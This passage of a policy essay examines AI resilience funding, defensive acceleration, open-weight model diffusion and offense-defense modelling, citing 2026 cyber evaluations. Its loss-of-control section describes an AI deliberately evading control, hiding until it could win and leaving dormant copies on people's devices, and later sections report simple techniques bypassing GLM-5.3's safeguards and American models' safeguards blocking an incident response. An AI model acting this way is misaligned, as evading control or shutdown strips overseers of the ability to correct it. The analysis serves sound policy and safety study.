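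- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term policies, such as a requirement to screen DNA orders.

The framework includes state capacity in resilience, and its proposed measures of that capacity are tax revenue as a share of the economy, control of territory, and the impartiality of public services. These measures make the objection about weak governments testable in principle.

Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia. Many of their biological figures came from the 2021 Global Health Security Index, which ranked Australia fifth in the world for health system capacity and first for real-time disease surveillance and reporting. But the country had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6, and one expert source called its stocks of medical countermeasures generally too small. In a small Queensland survey, only two of six hospitals had trained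 for a chemical or biological incident in the previous year.

Australia also ranked second in the world on the index's measure of responsible science and control of risky research, although it scored only 50 per cent and didn't require companies to screen synthetic DNA before selling it. Ranking above other countries is weak evidence of being safe. Gandhi and colleagues had trouble throughout judging whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience would be enough. They didn't calculate an overall score and could conclude only that Australia might have room to improve its stockpiles, screening, training and computer security.

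The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against harms from AI. This lack of evidence matters less for biological defences than for deepfake detectors, because doctors have long experience of using quarantine and vaccines in natural epidemics. But that experience doesn't show how well the same defences would work against a disease designed to defeat them.

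### Money and programmes in 2026

In October, Britain announced one of the larger programmes, worth about 600 million pounds according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Most of the money is for defence against health and security threats from AI. The largest share goes to biosecurity, including 65 million pounds to develop countermeasures against pathogens and 100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab.

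The laboratory will concentrate at first on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to another 200 million pounds between them, largely in credits for using their models. Those credits are hard to compare with cash because the companies set the price of their own models. The arrangement also brings back a chokepoint, because an order like the one the US government gave Anthropic in June could leave British scientists without some of these models during an epidemic. The laboratory would be wise to keep some capable open-weight models on its own machines.

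The research could also help attackers. A model that predicts how a virus will respond to a treatment may be useful to someone who wants the treatment to fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that well-intentioned work on resilience can increase risk in this way, so the laboratory will need to restrict access to some of what it develops.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the AI Security Institute will get an additional 120 million pounds. Testing models before release is a large part of the institute's work, but its Societal Resilience Team monitors how people use advanced AI in different settings and advises the government on the risks. The institute has also awarded 20 projects seed grants of up to 200,000 pounds each to study how to protect critical infrastructure and systems such as finance and healthcare, according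 to *Strengthening AI resilience*. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience.

Philanthropic money is harder to count. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of 25 billion dollars would be by far the largest sum, but technical work on AI resilience is only one of the causes it covers. A fund that Microsoft and OpenAI created specifically for societal resilience has 2 million dollars. For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites 33.9 billion dollars of private investment in generative AI in 2024 alone, and pledges of 500 billion dollars over four years for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Defence doesn't have to cost as much as the technology it guards against, but the sums committed to resilience don't suggest that anyone has yet made it their main strategy.

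Open-weight developers have a particular reason to contribute to resilience, since they can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making open release depend on demonstrated safety and pairing it with investment in public preparedness. A government could use that idea to time a release, by checking whether the hospitals and DNA suppliers most likely to need new defences already have them.

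### Loss of control

All of this assumes a human attacker. Losing control of AI is a harder problem. Gandhi and colleagues left it out of their framework because nobody had defined it well enough to measure how ready a society is for it.

Bernardi and colleagues do apply their chain to a gradual version, in which companies, governments and armies hand over important decisions because AI seems cheaper or better at making them. Regulators could forbid such handovers in some jobs until a system has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials for new drugs. Institutions could insist on human approval and protect whistleblowers, and governments could remove AI systems that had made harmful decisions. These ordinary administrative measures could work as long as people notice the problem while they still have the authority and skill to take the decisions back.

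A system that resists removal poses a different problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Some of the costly cases are accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to supervise. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices collapse, could stop these accidents, and Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce them now with little political difficulty.

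If an AI system deliberately evades control, the government would have to escalate its response. It could isolate the system, then close data centres or parts of the internet, and in the worst case shut down the electricity supply. That last step could disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people. Resilience makes a shutdown less damaging, so leaders can order one sooner.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an escaped system would cause 100 billion pounds of damage and that a shutdown would certainly stop it. If the shutdown costs 20 billion, it is worth ordering only when the chance that the threat is real exceeds 20 per cent. If food reserves and backup power reduce the cost to 5 billion, that threshold falls to 5 per cent. These preparations would also help after a storm or a cyberattack, so the case for them doesn't depend on AI escaping control.

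Gruetzemacher also wants to turn impossible cases into merely costly ones, by relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system couldn't get round. For example, robots might stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic permission built into their hardware, and power stations might have manual switches that no software could override. Gruetzemacher presents this as politically easier than slowing AI down. That is believable for switches in power stations, but much less so for robots, because the rule would have to bind manufacturers everywhere. The robot rule is another hardware restriction, with the same enforcement problems as location checks on chips. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that many such measures may achieve little unless countries adopt them worldwide, and that it is unclear who could manage the work.

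Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to superintelligence, think a serious incident of this kind would be unmanageable. A system far more capable than its opponents would have good reason to hide until it could win, and might use a method nobody had thought to guard against. Gruetzemacher's plan is vulnerable to this because it starts by trying to identify every scenario in which people couldn't regain control. It also assumes that today's secure systems would withstand a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher argues that strong defences might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, but they might equally persuade it to wait and prepare more carefully. Gruetzemacher even describes how a contained system could leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, ready to restart once the authorities relaxed.

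Resilience therefore looks useful against accidents and AI systems that are dangerous but still limited. For a much more capable system, Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument, and preventing anyone from building it would be far safer than planning to recover from it.

The British government is preparing for incidents that people could still manage. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will study how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies it usually plans for. The government may also use its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI that evades human oversight, and will look at how organisations could report near misses. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still wanted companies to show restraint: "if you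 cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

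## Faster defensive technology and wider access to AI

A hospital preparing for an epidemic can only use vaccines, masks and detectors that already exist. Two further strategies aim to give defenders better tools. People often confuse them because supporters of both are optimistic about technology and wary of central control. Defensive acceleration speeds up the development of particular technologies that protect people. Diffusion gives more people access to general-purpose AI, which its supporters expect to help defenders more than attackers. A government could adopt either strategy without the other, for example by funding vaccine research while keeping AI models closed, or by encouraging open-weight models while spending nothing on defence.

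### Buterin's case for defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin published "My techno-optimism" in late November 2023. Fortune (2023) describes it as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto with a similar title by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed that technology had done enormous good and that even a decade's delay would be very harmful. But he thought the direction of technology mattered as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone wouldn't lead it in the right direction.

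The idea has an older root in Bostrom's differential technological development, the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, a detailed commentary, Nielsen (2023) reads Buterin's essay as an account of what taking that principle seriously would involve. Unlike Bostrom, Buterin originally wrote little about slowing any technology down, and he adds a condition about power, that protection mustn't depend on trusting a small group.

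That condition comes from Buterin's view of politics. He thinks people can live safely without a powerful protector in places that are easy to trade with but hard to invade, such as Switzerland. He expects fighting followed by rule by the strongest where attack is easy. He therefore wants technology that makes defence easier without giving central authorities more control.

Buterin (2025) illustrates this in *d/acc* with a story about a new virus in 2042. A software update lets pocket air testers recognise the virus, and air filters in most buildings already slow its spread. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months. Nobody imposes a lockdown, and the defences would work equally well whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

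Buterin argues for combining defence, decentralisation and acceleration by considering what would go wrong without each. If people spread power widely without favouring defensive technology over weapons, they may keep any single group from taking charge, but a catastrophe could happen at any time. Someone who offers protection might also never give up the power that comes with it. This approach also would not stop AI systems from becoming more powerful than humanity as a whole.

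Buterin fears that if a small group controls the defences, that group will become the danger. His examples come from the Covid pandemic. Research funded by several governments may have caused it, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures provoked a political backlash. The first claim is unproven, as his "may" implies, but the other two don't depend on it. He also ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather see one organisation monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead, or delay it by ten years for everybody. A majority chose delay every time. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to like alternatives to state-run currency, so their distrust of central control is unsurprising.

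Buterin's last case is a society that decentralises its defences but tries to stay safe by slowing technology down. He thinks such a society would lose too many benefits, and that whoever cheated most would get ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked in some cases, including nuclear nonproliferation so far, but says it can't work forever. That last point is his weakest argument against restriction, because a restriction that lasts until a defence is ready doesn't have to work forever.

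People can support decentralised defence without wanting everybody to have the most powerful AI. Some opponents of central control want many companies to develop many AIs, so that none can dominate the rest. Buterin doubts that this balance would last, because many markets turn into monopolies and a self-improving AI might quickly pull ahead of its rivals. He would rather develop AI as a tool that stays under close human direction. An advocate of diffusion may be satisfied once enough people have access to strong models, but Buterin would still be concerned about what those models can do without humans.

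### Who would pay for it

Nielsen's main practical complaint is that the 2023 essay doesn't explain how to make safety profitable. The makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he suggests the world would have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Those who provide clean air and secure software also capture little of the value they create.

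By 2025 Buterin had proposed some ways to fund such projects without leaving the choice to a central planner, although they are mostly experimental. Quadratic funding, which he had worked on earlier, tended to favour popular projects and overlook obscure but essential software. Under his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, because people are bad at judging large totals. In one well-known study, people offered roughly 80 dollars to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000. Each juror answers only a few questions, competing AI models estimate the remaining answers, and the estimates from the models that best match the jurors determine how the money is divided.

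Buterin would also make companies partly liable if an AI system hacked into their equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners of neglected servers a reason to secure them, even if they would never join a voluntary programme. But it could bankrupt a hospital that was the victim of an attack, so a government that adopted the rule would need to help poorer organisations comply.

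### Defensive tools that help attackers

Choosing which technologies to speed up is hard because many, such as tools for finding software flaws, help attackers as well as defenders. Nielsen notes that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive, and Buterin accepts that his categories will be imperfect.

The objection that defensive tools can also help attackers is much stronger for some tools than for others. Attackers cannot use an air filter to start an epidemic or an offline backup to break into a bank. The difficult cases are tools that reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. A sensible defensive strategy would fund filters and backups first. It would also include a small amount of restriction, limiting access to early results from the riskier tools until someone had fixed the weaknesses they found.

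*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favours isn't very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way. This is reasonable advice for someone choosing research projects, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to publish a model's weights, because the company needs some idea of whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

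Even a large technical lead may not be enough for defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that a very capable AI system for predicting how proteins behave might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker system. The problem would be worse in a field where AI was approaching the limit of what was possible, because defenders with the best model would have hardly any lead.

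Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make if they knew how. These resemble the easy atomic bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment. Nielsen thinks defensive acceleration is very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he sees it as a good start but thinks the only likely safeguard is not to discover them. Buterin's approach has no method for deciding which discoveries to avoid, and his preference for open research would make a mistake harder to contain.

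### When there is little time

The objection to his first essay that Buterin found most compelling was that speeding up good technology wouldn't be enough if powerful AI arrived soon. People could build all the defences he describes if it were fifty years away, but some AI safety researchers expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that, on that schedule, governments would also have to slow down dangerous technology.

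He largely accepted this. If the risk were high and time short, he would begin with liability rules. If those weren't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power sharply for a year or two. He regards both measures as temporary, because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer can do today. If time is short, defensive acceleration therefore depends on somebody restricting AI for long enough to build the defences, which is very close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer.

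A lack of time affects some defences more than others. A software company can repair a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers in days. Improving ventilation means sending workers into every school and office, which could take many years. AI can speed up the design of a filter or a vaccine, as Buterin hopes, but it won't speed up installation nearly as much. Governments that expect dangerous biological capabilities soon should therefore start with the slow physical work, even though software may offer quicker successes.

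### The case for wide access

The argument for diffusion is mostly about software. Saxe published a short version on 1 July 2026, the day after the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers already have strong models. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and an attacker can remove their safety training and train them further for hacking.
2. Attackers have less to gain from AI. A skilled, well-funded team can already get into any organisation it wants by traditional methods.
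3. Defenders have more people and more computing power. They control the systems under attack and can test them before release.
4. Defenders are currently losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly.
5. Companies should therefore make their best cyber models widely available through services that they monitor for abuse.

Kapoor and Narayanan's history of fuzzers supports the third step, since defenders came to benefit most from tools that anyone could download. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about relying on a few suppliers, which is another reason for wide access.

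The second step is weaker than it looks, because Saxe's observation covers only skilled teams. Elite hackers may gain little from AI, but they are rare. The larger danger is that AI gives mediocre hackers some of the skills of an elite team, so that many more of them can get into an ordinary company.

The fourth step assumes that people who are losing will respond quickly. Saxe's own list of common weaknesses is a reason to doubt this. It includes administrator pages exposed to the internet, accounts without a second login check, out-of-date software with known flaws, and staff with more access than they need. Organisations could have fixed all of these without a frontier model. AI could make the work cheaper, but someone still has to approve it and accept the disruption. An attacker can adopt a new model the same day and can tolerate it failing 99 times out of 100.

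Saxe also argued that "the sky is not falling", because AI tools for deceiving people had been available for a few years without transforming crime, and assessments by AI companies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suggested that AI was mostly improving existing methods. That was a fair reading in July, but in late September and early October an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, cites public accounts that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attack fits Saxe's prediction that criminals would prefer open-weight models to monitored services, though it fits less well with the idea that defenders have plenty of time to adapt.

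### Publishing the weights

Wide access through a hosted service and wide access through open weights require separate arguments, because nobody can recall published weights.

In July, 32 technology companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, asked American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). They accepted that open-weight models carry risk, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also thought outside researchers would find problems and develop safeguards if they could examine the models.

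Open-source software offers some support for this. The legal scholar Peter Swire has argued that publishing code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity encourages programmers to fix them. An army, by contrast, doesn't publish a map of its minefields, because outsiders have little to teach it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) uses Swire's contrast to discuss whether scientists should publish AI research.

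Releasing a model openly can make systems built with it more secure without making the model itself less dangerous. When a volunteer finds a security flaw in an open-source web server, the maintainers publish a fix and users have a reason to install it. If a researcher finds that an open-weight model can design a weapon, the developer can also publish a safer version, but an attacker has every reason to keep the old one.

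As an example, the House Homeland Security Committee cites a September report by an American developer that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks without human help. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee estimates that removing the model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

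Saxe concedes that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers more capability that nobody could monitor. He would release them anyway because, he argues, businesses will otherwise use Chinese ones. He imagines models under China's indirect control doing 80 per cent of the AI work in liberal democracies, including running commands on their servers. He says this risk "dramatically outweighs" the help to attackers, but he doesn't estimate the size of either. His conclusion also requires American models to substantially replace Chinese ones. If businesses used both, attackers would gain a better model and most of the dependence on China would remain.

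### What happens when both sides get more

Much of this dispute turns on what happens when attackers and defenders both improve. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, showed that the answer can change as they invest more. They describe an attack with a simple function:

expected success = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Earlier scholars often described the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio between what the attacker invests and what the defender invests. On this view, if an attacker needs 3 million dollars to beat a defender who has spent 1 million, then 6 million will beat 2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that doubling both sums might help one side more than the other.

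A wall along half of a country's border achieves little, because an invader can go round it. A wall along the whole border costs about twice as much but is far more than twice as effective. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with the fortifications France built before the Second World War. France didn't extend them along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap.

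They found a similar pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. When investment is low, increases on both sides help the attacker, who gets better at finding places the defender hasn't covered. When investment is high, further increases help the defender, who eventually covers nearly everything.

In a hypothetical program with 100 flaws, each search has a 10 per cent chance of finding any particular flaw. An attacker and a defender each make *n* independent searches, so each finds, on average, a share *p* = 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> of the flaws. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone finds, on average 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

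| Searches by each side | Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 |
| 5 | 41% | 24 |
| 10 | 65% | 23 |
| 20 | 88% | 11 |
| 40 | 99% | 1.5 |

If attackers and defenders each run five searches instead of one, the program becomes much less safe, but if they each run forty instead of ten, it becomes much safer. Giving everybody better AI could therefore help either side, depending on how thoroughly defenders already search and how much better the AI is.

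The defender may have to search a lot before it is safe, because one flaw can be enough for an attacker. If each side searches 40 times, the attacker still has about a 77 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. At 60 searches each, that chance falls to about 16 per cent. But the example understates the defender's chances by assuming that the two sides search independently. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches before release can repair many of them first.

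The result depends on defenders investing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about organisations that are slow to adopt new security measures. In the example above, an attacker who makes 20 searches against a defender who makes one will have about 79 usable flaws. The same release may benefit a large software company and leave a small hospital worse off.

A defender's success also depends on whether it can cover everything. A program contains a limited number of flaws, at least until somebody changes the code. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern may hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. Biology looks less promising than software, because there are far more possible pathogens than anybody could prepare for individually. Filters and masks avoid that problem because they work against many airborne diseases. This is a good reason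 to prefer Buterin's general defences to a race between AI-designed viruses and AI-designed cures.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also let vetted defenders use a model first. The developer checks who they are and what they protect, gives them a version with fewer safeguards, and watches for abuse. Everyone else gets access later, or gets a version that refuses the riskiest requests. This approach requires restriction to work for only a few months.

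The same invented program shows the appeal of giving defenders a head start. Suppose that each side can make five searches with current tools, which leaves 24 usable flaws, and that a new model allows 20 searches. If only the defender has the new model, the number of usable flaws falls to about 5. Once attackers have it too, the number rises to 11, which is still fewer than the original 24.

A defender without access does much worse. If attackers can make 20 searches and the defender only five, the attackers will have about 52 usable flaws, more than twice as many as at the start. It therefore matters a great deal who counts as a defender. A bank with a security department can easily prove its identity and sign a contract. A volunteer who maintains a small program that the bank depends on may find that harder, as O'Shei warned about the scheme for GPT-6 Cyber. A hospital in a country with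 few ties to American companies may also find it harder.

Giving more defenders access to a model makes it more likely that an attacker will get in, because any of them might have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. If each approved organisation had a one in a thousand chance of leaking access to an attacker, the chance of at least one leak would be 2 per cent with 20 organisations and about 86 per cent with 2,000. Monitoring can limit the damage from a leak, but a company that admits everyone who needs the model can't also keep out every attacker.

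Saxe would accept that risk because attackers can already use open-weight models without being monitored. That argument gets stronger as open-weight models catch up with hosted ones. A short head start is more useful while the hosted model is still clearly better, especially if the first users look for flaws in other people's software as well as their own. Volunteers could then receive fixes without access to the model, but would still need time to check and publish them.

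### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed that the United States restrict Chinese open-weight models and build more of its own. Their report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). One would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The report also recommends an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models in a product for its buyers.

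The chairs compare these models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs fear that AI will be harder to remove, because a business can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how a Chinese model behaves.

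Evidence from the companies they investigated supports part of this. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A bill of materials would address this lack of disclosure.

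The evidence of dependence is more mixed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb runs its versions of Chinese models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. So far, these ties are much weaker than those between a national telephone network and the equipment in its towers.

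The US government was already moving in the same direction. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

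Providing an American alternative will be the harder part. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that in October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that tracks AI usage, were all Chinese. American companies publish some models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron. The chairs want the government to use such developers' products and give the developers access to federal computing resources. Without a cheap substitute, a ban would raise costs for federal contractors while other businesses kept using Chinese models.

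CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, had argued in August against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It recommended gathering better evidence of those risks while acting directly to weaken China's AI developers. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. The emphasis on safety matters because the chairs' proposals combine two problems that need different solutions. A ban on Chinese models in federal work could protect the government from a supplier it doesn't trust, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading Zhipu's model.

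The chairs separately recommend sharing information about threats and strengthening defences, which would help against criminals whichever models they used. But the American open-weight initiative could help criminals. If it produced a model as good at hacking as Zhipu's, and nobody had found a way to make its safeguards permanent, an attacker could probably remove them just as cheaply.

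## How much time restriction buys and what defenders do with it

Keeping a highly capable model closed mostly gives defenders time before attackers have a comparable open-weight model. Its value depends on how long that time lasts and how much defenders get done in it. Events in 2026 give some evidence on both, though nearly all of it concerns software.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous use of AI, and it ends when the capability behind it is widely available. If *B* is the length of the buffer and *R* is the time defenders need to adapt, both in months, then:

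*B* = date of wide availability − date of a clear forecast

exposure = the larger of 0 and *R* − *B*

Suppose researchers forecast a capability three months before the first closed model has it, and an open-weight model catches up six months after that. The buffer is nine months. If hospitals, banks and software makers need 15 months to prepare, they are exposed for six months. The table shows what would change that.

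| Case | *B* | *R* | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Spread comes three months later | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Forecast comes three months earlier | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Defenders adapt in nine months | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Toner would lengthen the buffer by slowing the spread of a capability and by forecasting it earlier. She thinks developers already slow the spread by keeping frontier models private, while open equivalents follow months or years later. For better forecasts, she points to uplift trials, in which a company measures how much its model helps people with a dangerous task. An earlier forecast has the same effect in the formula as a later spread, and it takes nothing away from legitimate users, but it helps only if people act on it. If defenders in the example don't start work until the capability appears, they lose three months of the buffer and spend nine months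 exposed.

The formula pessimistically treats everyone as unprotected until the last job is done. If defenders instead make steady progress over the 15 months, they have done 60 per cent of the work when the capability spreads. They finish the other 40 per cent over the next six months, so an average of 20 per cent is undone during that time, which is equivalent to 1.2 months with no protection at all. A three-month delay cuts this to 0.3 months, removing three quarters of the exposure instead of half. The benefit would be smaller if defenders did the easy jobs first and attackers targeted whatever was left.

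Both numbers can also change without warning. Toner notes that a new technique might suddenly make already-public models much better at hacking, which would shorten the buffer. She also worries that critical infrastructure providers may find it extremely hard to overhaul their security, which would lengthen *R*.

### How far open models trail

Nobody can measure the whole buffer until it is over, but several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They match an open-weight model with a closed model that has similar scores and count the months between the two releases.

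Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. Its tests include 70 short tasks. Some would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, while others usually need a specialist with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

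AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are a better guide to how the models compare than to how they would perform against a well-defended real network.

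The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, agreed about the shorter lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 was far behind the best closed models of the time. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, in which models try to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, against 57 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI later reported that Kimi K3 had reached 32 per cent in July.

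The research group Epoch AI measured a longer lag in *Open-weight models*, which puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the leading closed models on a cyber index. Epoch AI also found that the lag in general ability has averaged only four months since January.

| Tester | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber tests | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 |
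| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber tests, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability, average | 4 |

CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber than in general ability, and Epoch AI found the reverse. They tested different models with different questions, so a difference of two or three months between testers probably doesn't mean much. The narrowing that AISI found is better evidence of a trend, because it comes from one organisation using similar methods, though AISI can't say whether it will continue.

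Estimates of the lag can err in either direction. AISI didn't try hard to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it found. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on, and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may serve a degraded version. The evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate than about half a year, give or take a few months.

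An open model that catches up is often much cheaper to run, so a short lag also understates how much changes. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who had to choose targets carefully with Opus 4.5 could try about 45 times as many with DeepSeek V4-Pro on the same budget.

The lag is also less useful to defenders than it seems for predicting when a particular closed model will have an open rival. AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. If closed models improve in jumps, open ones might take much longer than usual to follow, although in this case they didn't.

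### Project Glasswing and GLM-5.3

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Because it expected other developers to reach the same level eventually, it kept the model off general sale and gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws first. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the programme began with about 50 partners and that Anthropic expanded it in June.

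The head start lasted a little under five months. In August Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained through practice to find flaws. Zhipu also considered its model risky, so it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

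GLM-5.3 had caught up more on some tasks than on others. Zhipu reported that it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. It was weaker at turning flaws into exploits. Baptista and Chen report in a wire story that it scored 54.4 per cent on a test of that skill, against 78 per cent for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's score is close to the 57 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, though CAISI and Zhipu may have run their tests differently.

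Other testers agreed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance on earlier open models. On 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated its ability to develop exploit code at more than twice its predecessor's. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once; it never completed the other ten. This was still Irregular's best result for an open model.

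Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, so it has a reason to stress this difference. The difference also matters less once the weights are public.

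Zhipu argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Some evidence supports this. By Zhipu's own count, its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models because safeguards had stopped American models from helping. A restriction does harm when the victim of an attack can't get past it in time, even if it also stops some attackers.

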